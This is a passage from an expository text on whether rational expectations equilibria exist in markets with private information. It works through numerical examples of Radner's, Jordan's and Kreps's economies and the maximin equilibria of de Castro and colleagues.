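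Grossman and Stiglitz used this result to argue against the efficient-markets hypothesis, the claim that prices reflect all available information. It also limits how well Radner's theorem describes markets. In his proof, each additional asset makes it less likely that two signals share the same prices. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, an additional security can give uninformed traders a second price, which may let them separate the news from the noise. If they can, the incentive to collect news disappears. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that there can't be as many securities as states of nature, because if there were, no competitive equilibrium would exist.

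A revealing price can harm traders even when information is free. Hu and Qin (2013) analyse a competitive financial market with fully revealing prices and find that every trader's expected gain from trade falls as more traders become informed. Traders can't insure each other against a risk once the price has revealed its outcome to everyone.

The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox depends on how prices form as well as on what they reveal. Milgrom (1981), in *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding*, objects that most rational expectations models don't describe price formation, and he replaces the market with an auction. Bidders can buy information before they bid, and in his two-stage version the price is fully revealing even though the information is costly. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, all traders can condition their orders on a price that already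 contains the information, without anyone having to put it there.

Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, keeps a competitive market with no noise but drops Grossman and Stiglitz's assumption that the asset is worth the same to everyone. Each trader's valuation has a common part and a private part. A bank, for example, may bid for cash partly for its resale value and partly because it is short of cash. Each trader's signal mixes news about the two parts. She can learn the asset's average value from the price, but she still needs her signal to judge its value to her, so she has a reason to acquire one. Together, the price and her signal give her as much information as everyone's signals pooled. This works only if the traders' valuations aren't too closely correlated. The limit on the correlation is lower when information is more expensive or when traders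 know more to begin with. If the first bit of information costs nothing, any correlation short of perfect will do, but when all the valuations are identical, Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox returns.

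## Markets with a continuum of signals, where non-existence is not an accident

Radner's proof works for a finite list of signals because a small change to the economy can then make any two identical price lists differ. When a signal can take any value in a range, as a harvest forecast can, the full-information prices form a continuous curve. A small change can bend this curve but can't move each point separately, so stretches that overlap may still overlap after the change.

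### A price that rises and then falls

In Radner's two-trader asset market, the price of the first asset is the average of the two traders' weights. Suppose the state is a signal s, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that only Trader 1 sees. Trader 1's weight is 0.3 + 0.4s, and Trader 2's is 0.5 + 0.4s − 0.8s².

| Signal s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1's weight | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
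| Trader 2's weight | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Full-information price | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.40 |

The full-information price peaks at s = 0.5, and every other signal has the same price as a signal on the other side of the peak. At a price of 0.475, Trader 2 can't tell whether her weight should be 0.55 or 0.35, so these prices can't form a fully revealing equilibrium.

In the two-state market, raising one weight from 0.60 to 0.62 restored an equilibrium. Here, adding 0.02s to Trader 2's weight only moves the peak from 0.5 to 0.5125, and pairs of signals on either side of it still lead to the same prices. The peak doesn't disappear until the added term reaches 0.8s.

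The argument so far rules out only fully revealing equilibria, but equilibria in which several signals share a price are also impossible. The market clears when Trader 1's weight plus Trader 2's expected weight equals twice the price. Trader 2 sees only the price, so her expected weight is the same at any two signals with the same price. Trader 1's weight must then also be the same at both signals, which is impossible because it is strictly increasing in s. Any equilibrium must therefore be fully revealing, and since no fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is no REE. The argument still holds after any change to the weights that is small in both level and slope, because Trader 1's weight still rises with s and the full-information price keeps its peak.

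Without the rising weight, a full-information price that rises and then falls rules out a fully revealing equilibrium but not a partially revealing one. Suppose Trader 1's weight is 0.6 − (s − 0.6)² and Trader 2's is 0.4 + 0.2s. The full-information price again rises and then falls, with its peak at s = 0.7, so no equilibrium reveals everything. But Trader 1's weight is now the same at any two signals equally far from 0.6, such as 0.3 and 0.9. If the price pools each such pair, Trader 2 expects a weight of 0.52, and the market clears at a different price for each pair. When s is 0.3 or 0.9, for example, the price is 0.515, and Trader 2 knows that s is one of the two but not which. Signals below 0.2 have no partner, and the price reveals them. This is a partially revealing REE, and it survives small smooth changes to the weights.

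Other economists have found partially revealing equilibria that don't depend on a coincidence. Pietra and Siconolfi (1996), in *Extrinsic Uncertainty and the Informal Role of Prices*, credit Lawrence Ausubel with one in which traders still have different information in equilibrium. Heifetz and Polemarchakis, in *Partial Revelation with Rational Expectations*, build one in which no trader knows the state or how much the others have traded.

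### Counting dimensions

Jerry Green's 1977 example showed that non-existence can persist under small changes to the economy, and Jordan and Radner (1982) gave another such example in *Rational expectations in microeconomic models*. The economies without an equilibrium then contain an open set, meaning that any sufficiently small change to an economy in the set leaves it in the set. Radner's exceptional economies do not, since almost any small change to one of them leads out of the exceptional set.

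Whether an equilibrium exists depends on how many independent numbers describe the signals and how many relative prices there are to reveal them. Jordan classifies the results by comparing these two dimensions.

If the signals have fewer dimensions than the prices, fully revealing equilibria exist generically. With one signal and two relative prices, the curve of prices may cross itself, as in the temperature example, but normally only at isolated points, and a randomly drawn signal has zero probability of producing one of them.

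If the signals and relative prices have the same dimension, there are open sets of economies with no equilibrium. The example in which the price rises and then falls is one such case, with one signal and one relative price. On a line, the price can return to an earlier value only by retracing its path, so whole ranges of signals share their prices with other signals.

Jordan proved that when the signals have more dimensions than the prices, a residual set of economies has equilibria arbitrarily close to fully revealing, even though no continuous price function can give every signal its own price. A residual set is what remains after removing a sequence of thin sets, where a set is thin if every region, however small, contains a smaller region that the set misses entirely. The irrational numbers are an example, since they remain after removing the fractions one at a time. This guarantee is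 weaker than Radner's, because an economy in Jordan's residual set may have economies outside the set arbitrarily close to it, just as every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. A residual set can even have probability zero.

Suppose Trader 1 sees two signals, her own weight v and Trader 2's weight w, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7. Trader 2 sees only the price. As before, the market can't clear at the same price for two different values of v, so the price has to reveal v. In one equilibrium, the price is (v + 0.5)/2. Trader 2 works out v from this price but learns nothing about w, so she acts on its average, 0.5.

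There is also an equilibrium in which she learns almost everything. Let the price be (k + v)/1000, where k is a whole number chosen to bring the price close to its full-information level. If v is 0.437 and w is 0.612, the full-information price is 0.5245 and the equilibrium price is 0.524437. Trader 2 reads v from the digits after the third decimal place. The price is also half the sum of v and her expectation of w, so she expects w to be 2 × 0.524437 − 0.437, or about 0.6119. This expectation is correct because the price function sorts the possible values of w into narrow groups, and the average of each group is exactly the value its price implies. The market then clears exactly, and Trader 2 knows w to within a few thousandths. Putting v after the sixth decimal place instead of the third makes her knowledge of w a thousand times more precise.

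It's hard to imagine a market arriving at such a price function. The price jumps whenever w passes from one group to the next, and its later digits encode information. Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, note that the price functions in Jordan's general construction are discontinuous everywhere and conclude that they don't describe realistic market behaviour. Jordan's theorem therefore restores existence formally, but it assumes that traders know the price function and read prices with perfect precision.

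### Adding noise to the supply

Financial economists usually deal with the problem by adding noise. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the supply of the risky asset is random, so the price depends on both the informed traders' signal and the supply. The economy then has more signals than prices, where before it had equal numbers of each. Martin Hellwig's 1980 model does the same with many traders, each with their own information, and *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy* (1981), by Diamond and Verrecchia, gives an explicit formula for the equilibrium of a similar market. These models assume normally distributed variables and exponential utility, which make the traders' demands linear and the equilibrium easy to solve for.

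Pálvölgyi and Venter show how an equilibrium of this kind works. A trader who knows the price function and her own demand can deduce from the price what the informed have bought, less the random supply. This gives her the same kind of noisy signal as Grossman and Stiglitz's w, written here as s − Cu, where s is the signal, u is the supply and C is a constant. If half the traders are informed, the payoff and the signal error each have variance 1, supply has mean zero and variance 0.25, and risk aversion is 1, then C is 2 and the price is about 0.43(s − 2u). A signal of 1 with average supply gives a price of 0.43, and so does a signal of 2 with an extra half unit per trader for sale. The uninformed can't tell these two cases apart, so they sell about 0.14 units each in both.

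They also prove that this is the only equilibrium with a continuous price function, but others exist if the price can jump. One way to construct them is to divide the combinations of signal and supply into regions and give each region a separate range of prices. An uninformed trader then learns from the price both s − Cu and which region she is in, so she may be able to tell a large supply from bad news. With a fine enough division, the price reveals the signal almost perfectly despite the noise, and the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox returns. Hellwig's model has such equilibria too. Noise therefore hides the signal only if something else, such as an assumption of continuity, excludes these equilibria.

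The random supply also stands for trades that nobody in the model chooses to make. Pietra and Siconolfi call such noise ad hoc and look for a source consistent with every trader optimising. In their model, traders exchange assets before they know the prices at which goods will later sell. If several goods prices could clear the later market, traders' shared beliefs about how likely each one is affect what the assets are worth today, and suitable beliefs can make asset prices the same under every signal. They show that open sets of economies have non-revealing equilibria of this kind, but the beliefs have to be chosen to fit, because for a given number of possible goods prices, almost all probabilities would fail to hide the information.

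### Misread prices and markets that nearly clear

Allen (1985), in *The existence of rational expectations equilibria in a large economy*, instead considers traders who observe prices with noise. Their beliefs then change gradually as the price moves, as they do with the rough memory of prices in Kreps's economy. If each trader makes her own small error, the errors average out in a large economy, and total demand has no jumps.

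Suppose the market with the rising and falling price has a large crowd of identical copies of each trader, and the uninformed misread the price slightly. Their total demand depends only on the true price, so two signals still can't share a price, and a continuous price must always rise or always fall with s. As the errors shrink towards zero, such a price can only approach one that follows the full-information price up to s = 0.25 and then stays level at 0.475, the average full-information price over the remaining signals. Before the limit, the price still rises along the level stretch, but by amounts about as small as the errors. The uninformed therefore know the signal when it is below 0.25 but have only a vague idea of it otherwise, however small their errors.

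The other way out is to let supply and demand differ a little, as Allen did in a 1982 paper on approximate equilibria. This makes existence almost too easy to obtain. In the same market, the price can equal the full-information price, rounded so that its sixth decimal digit is even when s is below 0.5 and odd when it is above. Trader 2 can then tell which side of the peak the signal is on and infer its value almost exactly. Demand comes within about a thousandth of a unit of the supply of two units. But the sixth digit has nothing to do with scarcity, and using it as a signal resembles the trick with the price level in Kreps's economy. *The existence of fully rational expectations approximate equilibria with noisy price observations* (1985), also by Allen, avoids such codes by combining approximate market clearing with noisy observation of prices, which gives non-revealing approximate equilibria.

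### Traders with a simpler model of prices

In their 1982 paper, Robert Anderson and Hugo Sonnenschein kept exact market clearing but weakened the assumption about what traders know. Dutta and Morris describe the weaker requirement as mild. Traders must never see a price they had thought impossible, but they may still believe that prices which never occur are possible. Dutta and Morris note that this would be enough to restore an equilibrium in Kreps's economy.

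In Anderson and Sonnenschein (1985), *Rational Expectations Equilibrium with Econometric Models*, each trader estimates the relationship between prices, her private information and the state by least squares. She chooses the form of her model in advance, and its parameters must lie in a bounded set. In equilibrium, markets clear and each trader uses the best-fitting parameters in the set.

The bound matters in the market with the rising and falling price. Suppose Trader 2 predicts her weight as a straight-line function of the price. The slope that best fits the resulting prices and weights is always 2 below the one she uses. If she uses −10, for example, the best fit is −12. Without a bound, there is therefore still no equilibrium. If the set allows nothing steeper than −10, she keeps using −10, and the price rises from 0.45 at s = 0 to about 0.483 at s = 1.

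However, she makes an error she could notice. When s is 0.5, the price is about 0.467, and she expects a weight of 0.43 although the true weight is 0.5. Each price now corresponds to a single signal, so she could learn her true weight by looking up what had happened at that price before. She would then be Radner's trader again, and the equilibrium would disappear.

### Recent existence results

Newer work has mostly proved existence for particular kinds of market. *Dynamic Equilibrium with Insider Information and General Uninformed Agent Utility* (2022) allows the uninformed trader to have more general utility than exponential in a market that runs over time. The proof begins much as Radner's does, by finding an equilibrium in which the traders have common information. More general utility makes this harder because asset prices then change the value of traders' endowments, and therefore what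 they buy.

Cecchin, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Weak equilibria of a mean-field market model under asymmetric information*, study a market with two large populations, only one of which observes a certain random factor. They replace the individual traders with the limit as their number grows, then approximate that limit by simpler discrete problems to prove that a "weak" equilibrium exists, meaning that the solution may depend on randomness beyond what is given at the start. Under additional assumptions, their price also approximately clears a market with finitely many traders.

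*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) shows how much of the difficulty comes from learning from prices. Its model has several groups of traders and no random supply. If each group uses only its own information, a proof of a few lines shows that exactly one price always clears the market, because every group buys less as the price rises. If the groups also learn from the price, one must solve for a whole price function of everybody's signals. This requires knowing which sets of signals share a price, and those sets depend on what traders infer from that price.

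## Kreps's economy with maximin traders

The repairs discussed so far change how well traders read prices, how much they know about the price function, or how exactly supply has to equal demand. De Castro and colleagues keep Radner's assumptions on all three, but they drop measurability and have traders judge a plan by its worst outcome. Their proposal first circulated as a working paper in 2010 and was published in *Annals of Finance* almost a decade later.

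### The timing and the definition

Before a state occurs, all traders know the possible states, each other's partitions and the price function. Once it occurs, each trader learns which group of her partition it belongs to, sees the price, and keeps only the states that fit both. She plans a bundle for each remaining state and submits the whole plan. Later she receives and consumes one of the planned bundles.

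When she submits the plan she doesn't know which bundle she will have to pay for, and she may not even know her own endowment. De Castro and colleagues therefore require her to be able to afford every bundle in the state she planned it for. If Gᵢ(s) is the group of states she can't rule out when the true state is s, a plan y is within her budget if

p(s′)·y(s′) ≤ p(s′)·eᵢ(s′) for every state s′ in Gᵢ(s).

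Without this condition, a trader could choose as if she knew the state. Suppose the true state is a, she can't rule out b, and only the budget for a counts. She could then plan to consume a million loaves in b without paying for them. The worst outcome would always be the one in a, so she would pick the best bundle for a. *A new perspective to rational expectations* (De Castro, Pesce and Yannelis, 2011) states the budget constraint for the true state only, which taken literally allows this, but the published definition rules it out.

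A maximin REE is a price function p and an allocation x for which three conditions hold:

1. In every state, each trader can afford her bundle.
2. In every state s, no plan within her budget has a better worst outcome than xᵢ, where the worst outcome of a plan y is the lowest value of uᵢ(s′, y(s′)) over the states s′ in Gᵢ(s).
3. In every state the bundles add up to the total endowment.

Unlike the Bayesian definition, this one has no measurability condition.

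In 2011 de Castro and colleagues justified the worst-case ranking with an argument from earlier work by de Castro and Yannelis. A trader always sees which group of her partition has occurred, so she can learn from experience how often each group comes up. She can't learn this for the separate states within a group, so suppose she has probabilities only for the groups. She can then work out the expected utility of a plan only if its outcome is the same throughout each group. One way to evaluate the other plans is to consider every assignment of probabilities to the states that agrees with her probabilities for the groups, and to take the lowest expected utility.

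In the grain economy with equally likely states, Trader 1 knows that she will see "a or b" two thirds of the time. Suppose a plan gives her utility 4 in a, 2 in b and 1 in c. Before the harvest, she values it at ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1, or about 1.67, using the lower utility for "a or b". Once she learns "a or b", she values it at 2. The argument for using the lower utility is weaker if she later finds out which state occurred, since she could then count how often each state occurs, not just each group.

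### Solving the economy with two goods

In Kreps's exchange economy, each trader owns 1.5 units of x and 1.5 units of y, and only Trader 1 knows the state. Trader 2's utility is 2 log x + y in state 1 and log x + y in state 2. As before, r is the price of y divided by the price of x.

Different prices in the two states are still impossible, because Trader 2 would infer the state from them and behave exactly as a Bayesian would. So r has to be the same in both states, and Trader 2 has to plan without knowing which one has occurred.

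Take r = 1. She can then afford any bundle with x + y = 3, whichever state it is. In state 2 her best affordable bundle is 1 unit of x and 2 of y, written (1, 2), which is worth 2. In state 1 it is (2, 1), which is worth about 2.39. Since state 2 can never give her more than 2, no plan guarantees her more than 2. To guarantee that much, her plan has to contain (1, 2) for state 2 and any affordable bundle worth at least 2 for state 1. Many bundles qualify:

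| Bundle planned for state 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) | (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its utility in state 1 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Worst outcome of the plan | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

She ranks the plans with anywhere from 1 to 3 units of x equally, including the one that leaves her with her endowment in state 1.

Trader 1 knows the state and orders (1, 2) in state 1 and (2, 1) in state 2. That leaves Trader 2 with (2, 1) in state 1 and (1, 2) in state 2, and he accepts both. The market clears in both states at the same price, so this is a maximin REE.

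No other price works. If r is above about 0.68, state 2 limits her guarantee. She then insists on r units of x in state 2, where Trader 1 orders 2r, so the market clears only if 3r = 3, which gives r = 1. If r is below about 0.68, state 1 limits her guarantee. She then insists on 2r units in state 1, where Trader 1 orders r, so market clearing again requires r = 1, which contradicts r being below 0.68.

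The traders end up with the bundles they would have had if both had known the state, even though Trader 2 never learns it from the price. When Trader 2 was Bayesian, she placed the same order in both states, which made the prices differ. A maximin Trader 2 doesn't cause this difference, because in state 1 she is content with whatever Trader 1 leaves.

### Solving the version with a risky asset

In the financial version, trader 2 doesn't know whether the asset's mean payoff is 4 or 5, and the payoff would be random even if she did. De Castro and colleagues apply the worst-case rule only to the mean. For each possible mean, she still maximises expected consumption minus half its variance.

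Trader 2 owns 2 units of the asset in state 1 and 4 in state 2, but she doesn't know which when she trades. Suppose the price is 3 in both states and she ends up holding h units. Her payoff, measured in certain consumption, is

- 6 + h − h²/2 in state 1, which is highest at h = 1, where it equals 6.5
- 12 + 2h − h²/2 in state 2, which is highest at h = 2, where it equals 14.

State 1 is the worse state for trader 2, so the most she can guarantee herself is 6.5. To get it, she must sell 1 unit in state 1, which leaves her with exactly 1. In state 2 she will accept any holding worth at least 6.5, which means anything from about −1.9 to 5.9 units, where a negative holding means that she has sold more than she owns. Trader 1 wants to buy 1 unit in state 1 and 2 units in state 2. Trader 2 therefore sells those amounts, and the market clears at a price of 3 in both states.

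The width of that range shows how much the worst-case rule leaves out. She would agree at the outset to sell nearly 6 units in state 2 or to buy nearly 2 more, although some of these trades would leave her far happier afterwards than others.

When Trader 2 always starts with 2 units, the economy also has a maximin REE at a price of 3. She sells 1 unit in state 1 and none in state 2. In state 2 she would accept any holding between about 0.3 and 3.7.

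### Why an equilibrium always exists

De Castro and colleagues prove that a maximin REE exists in every economy with finitely many states where, in each state, every trader owns some of every good and has a continuous, quasi-concave utility function that rises when she gets more of everything. Quasi-concave means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

The proof treats each state s as a separate economy in which everyone knows the state. By the textbook theorem, this economy has an equilibrium with prices p(s) and bundles x(s). Together, the prices for all the states form a price function, and the bundles form an allocation. Supply equals demand in every state and every trader can afford her bundle, so it remains to check that no trader has a better plan. Suppose a trader has a plan y within her budget whose worst outcome is better than that of x. Let s′ be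 the state where x does worst among those she can't rule out. Then y gives her more utility than x in s′. But she can afford y(s′) at the prices p(s′), and x(s′) was already the best bundle she could afford at those prices, so there is no better plan.

This argument doesn't depend on what the prices reveal. Radner had to exclude economies where the full-information prices coincide in two states, but a maximin trader who can't tell two states apart at equal prices still has no better plan than her full-information bundles. The result therefore holds for all economies of this kind, not just almost all. De Castro and colleagues gave a longer proof in 2011, which required concave utility and limited the size of bundles before letting the limits grow. The shorter proof makes it clearer that the theorem is about full-information equilibria.

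The theorem also gives an equilibrium for Radner's own exceptional economy, where the full-information price is 0.45 in both states. Trader 2's weight on the first asset is 0.6 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, so in the maximin REE at that price she holds 1.33 units of it in state 1 and 0.67 in state 2. The best utility she can reach is about 0.045 in state 1 and 0.047 in state 2, so state 1 is slightly worse. She will therefore accept only between about 0.60 and 0.73 units of the first asset in state 2, if she spends the rest of her wealth on the second. Both the gap between the states and the range of acceptable bundles were larger in Kreps's exchange economy.

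### Which of the two changes does the work

The proposal changes both how traders rank plans and the requirement of equal bundles. Kreps's exchange economy is small enough to try each change separately.

| | Trader 2 must get the same bundle in both states | Her bundles may differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian Trader 2** | No equilibrium | Price of 1, full-information trades |
| **Maximin Trader 2** | No equilibrium | Price of 1, full-information trades |

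If the maximin Trader 2 must take the same bundle in both states, she orders a single amount of x at any common price, as the Bayesian does. At a price of 1 she orders 1 unit, so total demand is 2 units in state 1 and 3 in state 2, and the market clears only in state 2. No other common price clears the market in both states, because Trader 1 always wants twice as much x in state 2 as in state 1.

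If the Bayesian Trader 2 may plan different bundles for different states, she chooses the best bundle in each. At a price of 1, these are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is what Trader 1 leaves. Dropping measurability is therefore enough to restore the equilibrium, whereas worst-case reasoning does not restore it if measurability is kept.

The published theorem also covers this case. It applies to any way of ranking plans that meets two conditions. A trader who knows the state must rank plans by her utility in that state, and a plan must not become better when its outcome in one state becomes worse. Bayesian expected utility meets both conditions, as do Gilboa and Schmeidler's general rule and any mixture of expected utility with the worst case. Traders in the same economy can use different rules.

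De Castro and colleagues changed their minds on this point. In 2011 they wrote that there was "nothing wrong with the REE concept" except that it forces traders to be Bayesian. In the published paper, they say that dropping measurability is crucial for existence, and they use the maximin rule mainly to prove that the equilibrium is efficient and that traders have no reason to lie about the state.

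The maximin rule still matters to the existence result because it makes it easier to accept that the requirement is missing. A Bayesian who may plan different bundles in different states insists on (2, 1) in state 1, as if she could see the state. A maximin Trader 2 is indifferent between (2, 1) and her endowment in state 1, so someone else can choose for her.

That indifference can create a second equilibrium. Suppose Trader 2's weight on log x in state 1 is 2.5 instead of 2. The full-information price of x is then about 1.17 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so a fully revealing REE exists for both Bayesian and maximin traders. But the maximin economy also has an equilibrium with a price of 1 in both states. The most utility Trader 2 can guarantee herself is still 2. In state 1 Trader 1 leaves her the bundle (2, 1), which gives her a utility of about 2.73, so she accepts it. Had she known the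 state, she would have ordered 2.5 units of x and driven the price up. Because she accepts what Trader 1 leaves, her stronger taste for x doesn't affect the price. Once the state is known, both traders would gain if she bought a little more x from Trader 1, so this equilibrium is also inefficient.

Unlike Bayesian choices, maximin choices also depend on how utility levels compare between states. In the same economy, suppose Trader 2's utility in state 2 is higher by 1 whatever she consumes there, say because the weather is better. A Bayesian would make the same choices as before. For the maximin trader, state 1 is now the worse state, so she chooses her best bundle for that state. The equilibrium with equal prices then moves from a price of 1 to about 1.17 in both states.

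Both effects depend on complete ignorance of the probabilities. Suppose instead that Trader 2 is sure only that each state has a probability of at least 1%. Her worst-case expected utility then rises a little whenever her outcome in the better state improves, so she is no longer indifferent between (2, 1) and her endowment. De Castro and colleagues prove that if every probability distribution a trader considers assigns positive probability to every state she can't rule out, the equilibria without measurability are exactly the full-information equilibria.

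In many economies, the maximin, Bayesian and full-information equilibria are the same. This happens when each trader's tastes and endowment depend only on things she can observe, and she strictly prefers a mixture of two different bundles to the worse of them. If she planned different bundles for two states she can't tell apart, she could afford either bundle in either state. Choosing a half-and-half mixture in both states would then improve her worst outcome. So she chooses the same bundle in both, even though nothing requires her to. The maximin and Bayesian equilibria differ only when a trader's tastes or endowment depend on something she can't observe, as Trader 2's do in both of Kreps's economies.

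### Who delivers the right bundle?

In the equilibrium of Kreps's exchange economy, Trader 2 must receive 2 units of x in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2. She can't tell the states apart, so someone else must ensure that she receives the right amount. The obvious objection is that the model implicitly introduces an informed party.

De Castro and colleagues answer with their contract whose quantities are settled later. A trader who signs it accepts any of a set of bundles that she ranks equally at the time. A "Walrasian auctioneer", the imaginary official who finds market-clearing prices in textbooks, then uses information from the traders' plans to pick the bundle that makes supply equal demand. The trader finds out which bundle it is only after all trading is over, so she can't act on it. De Castro and colleagues take the idea of uncertain delivery from João Correia-da-Silva and Carlos Hervés-Beloso,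 whose traders choose lists of bundles. A weekly vegetable box is a rough equivalent, because the customer pays a fixed price and the farm decides what goes in, depending on a harvest that the customer hasn't seen.

This is a good answer for Kreps's economy, because the auctioneer doesn't have to know anything about states. Trader 1 orders 1 unit of x in state 1 and 2 units in state 2, and Trader 2 gets the rest. The auctioneer can't give Trader 2 the bundle (2, 1) in state 2 by mistake, because that would take 4 units of x in total and there are only 3. Such a mistake would hurt her, since that bundle is worth about 1.69 in state 2, less than the 2 she counted on. De Castro and colleagues say that a trader receives one of the bundles in her plan, and not necessarily the one for the true state. But when her tastes depend on the state, her guarantee holds only if she receives the right bundle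 for that state.

The answer is less convincing when the traders' orders don't identify the state. The theorem doesn't require the traders' pooled information to reveal the state. Suppose Trader 1 can't see the state in Kreps's economy either. By the theorem, the same price and bundles are still a maximin REE. Trader 1's worse state is state 1 and Trader 2's is state 2, and both plans are optimal. But each trader now submits the same plan in both states, so the auctioneer can't tell from the plans which of them should get the second unit of x. Either he observes the state himself, or delivery has to wait until the state becomes public. If delivery waits, the traders have in effect signed a contract contingent on the state, and it is unclear why they couldn't have done so in the Bayesian model.

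The definition doesn't explain why an auctioneer who can work out the state keeps it to himself until trading is over. In Kreps's economy his silence makes no difference, since an announcement would lead to the same trades at the same price. In the economy with the weight of 2.5, if he announced state 1 before trading ended, Trader 2 would order more x and the price would rise from 1 to 1.17. The equilibrium with equal prices survives there only because he says nothing. It is therefore probably best to read the maximin REE as a description of which outcomes are stable, not of how a market reaches them.

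### Infinitely many states

The theorem assumes finitely many states, but with Bayesian traders the worst failures occurred with infinitely many, as in the market where the full-information price rises and then falls.

With maximin traders, this market has a maximin rational expectations equilibrium (REE) in which the price at every signal is the full-information price. When Trader 2 sees a price of 0.475, she knows that the signal is either 0.25 or 0.75, so her weight on the first asset should be 0.55 or 0.35 respectively. Her full-information holdings of that asset are about 1.16 units at the first signal and 0.74 at the second, and they give her utilities of about 0.011 and 0.032, the highest she can reach at each signal. Her worst-case utility therefore can't exceed 0.011, and she reaches that only if she gets 1.16 units when the signal is 0.25. When the signal is 0.75, she accepts any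 holding worth at least 0.011, which includes 0.74 units. Trader 1's orders leave exactly these amounts, and the same reasoning applies at every other price. This equilibrium needs no noise, no misread prices and no information encoded in the later digits of the price.

Most of the general proof also carries over to infinitely many states. A plan may then have no worst outcome, only outcomes that get arbitrarily close to a lower limit. But if y has a better guarantee than x, x still gives less than y in some state, and the contradiction follows as before. The difficulty is combining the separate equilibria. An economy can have several equilibria in the same state, and we must choose one for each state so that prices and bundles vary regularly enough with the state for probabilities and averages to be defined. With finitely many states, any choice works. The market above has only one equilibrium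 for each signal, and it changes smoothly with the signal, so the problem doesn't arise.

In 2014, Anuj Bhowmik, Jiling Cao and Yannelis proved that a maximin REE exists in the general case, where the states form any complete probability space and there may be infinitely many states and traders. In *Rational Expectations Equilibria* (2015), Bhowmik and Cao showed for the same kind of economy that both Bayesian and maximin equilibrium allocations can be represented as ordinary market equilibria taken state by state. This extends the result that the three kinds of equilibrium coincide when traders' tastes and endowments depend only on what they can observe.

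He and Yannelis (2013), in *Equilibrium Theory under Ambiguity*, also combine maximin traders with infinitely many states, but their equilibrium isn't a rational expectations equilibrium, because the traders don't learn from prices. They prove that an equilibrium exists and that the equilibrium allocations are the same as the core allocations, which are those that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves.

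This match between equilibrium and core is a standard result for markets with very many small traders, but it can fail when traders learn from prices and there are infinitely many states. Bhowmik and Cao (2017), in *Ex-post Core, Fine Core and Rational Expectations Equilibrium Allocations*, study economies with a few large traders and a continuum of small ones. They define the core with the state known and show that, under their assumptions, it is never empty and contains every rational expectations equilibrium allocation. They also give an example with infinitely many states and only small traders in which the core differs from the set of equilibrium allocations.

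De Castro and colleagues conjecture that their theorem also extends to infinitely many goods. Economists use models with infinitely many goods when, for instance, they treat the same good delivered at different moments as different goods. With finitely many states, the existing proof covers much of this extension. It uses the number of goods only when it takes an equilibrium for each state from the textbook theorem, so any theorem that provides these equilibria for infinitely many goods also provides a maximin REE. Such theorems exist but need stronger assumptions. In many of these models no bundle counts as containing a safe margin of every good, so economists have to replace the condition that everyone owns some of everything with limits on how fast a trader's willingness to swap one good for another can change.

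## A three-state economy that tests whether maximin equilibria are efficient

The maximin REE that the existence proof constructs is a full-information equilibrium, so no reallocation in any state can help one trader without hurting another. But an economy can have other maximin equilibria, and Kreps's economy had an inefficient one when Trader 2's weight on log x in state 1 was 2.5 instead of 2. De Castro and colleagues give an example with three states, a, b and c, in which the extra equilibrium is also inefficient.

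### Two equilibria in the same economy

Two traders own loaves and cheeses. In the table, (2, 1) means 2 loaves and 1 cheese, and z is the number of loaves in a bundle times the number of cheeses.

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1's endowment | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Trader 2's endowment | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Utility of either trader | √z | √z | log(¼ + z) |
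| Full-information price of a cheese, in loaves | 1 | 2 | ½ |

Each trader sees only her own endowment, so Trader 1 can't tell a from b, and Trader 2 can't tell a from c. Both utility functions rise with z, so the traders have the same tastes in every state and always spend half their wealth on each good. In b and c they also have identical endowments, so they can gain from trade only in state a.

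The full-information prices differ across the three states, so they form a fully revealing REE for both Bayesian and maximin traders. In state a, each trader consumes (1.5, 1.5), which raises her utility from 1.41 to 1.5.

Now suppose a cheese costs half a loaf in states a and c, and 2 loaves in b as before. Trader 1 can tell a from b by the price, so she knows the state. In a, her endowment is worth 2.5 loaves, and she chooses 1.25 loaves and 2.5 cheeses. That leaves 1.75 loaves and 0.5 cheeses for Trader 2, who has given up 1.5 cheeses for 0.75 loaves.

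Trader 2 can't tell state a from state c, and her endowment is worth 2 loaves in both. We compare the plan that clears the market with not trading.

| Trader 2's plan | Utility in a | Utility in c | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep (1, 2) in both states | 1.41 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (1.75, 0.5) in a and (1, 2) in c | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

At this price, 0.81 is the most she can get in state c, so no plan guarantees her more. In state a she accepts any bundle worth at least 0.81. If she spends all her wealth, that means anything from about 0.18 to 1.82 loaves, which includes the 1.75 that Trader 1 leaves her. So this is a second maximin REE, and it is partially revealing. (There are no others. If the price were the same in a and b, for instance, Trader 1 would insist on keeping her endowment in a, and Trader 2's order would not match it.)

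Trader 2 accepts a plan that is never better for her than not trading, and is much worse in state a. The worst-case rule ranks the two plans equally because it depends only on state c.

The equilibrium is also inefficient. In state a, Trader 1 ends up with twice as many cheeses as loaves, and Trader 2 with three and a half times as many loaves as cheeses. If Trader 1 instead consumed 1.8 of each good and Trader 2 consumed 1.2 of each, Trader 1's utility would rise from 1.77 to 1.8 and Trader 2's from 0.94 to 1.2.

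The equilibrium still exists after small changes to endowments and utilities, because trader 2 gets 0.94 in a state where she would accept 0.81.

A Bayesian Trader 2 would reject the plan. At a price of half a loaf she would order (1, 2) whether the state was a or c, so the market would not clear in a. The Bayesian economy therefore has only the efficient, fully revealing equilibrium. In this example, the maximin rule adds an inefficient one.

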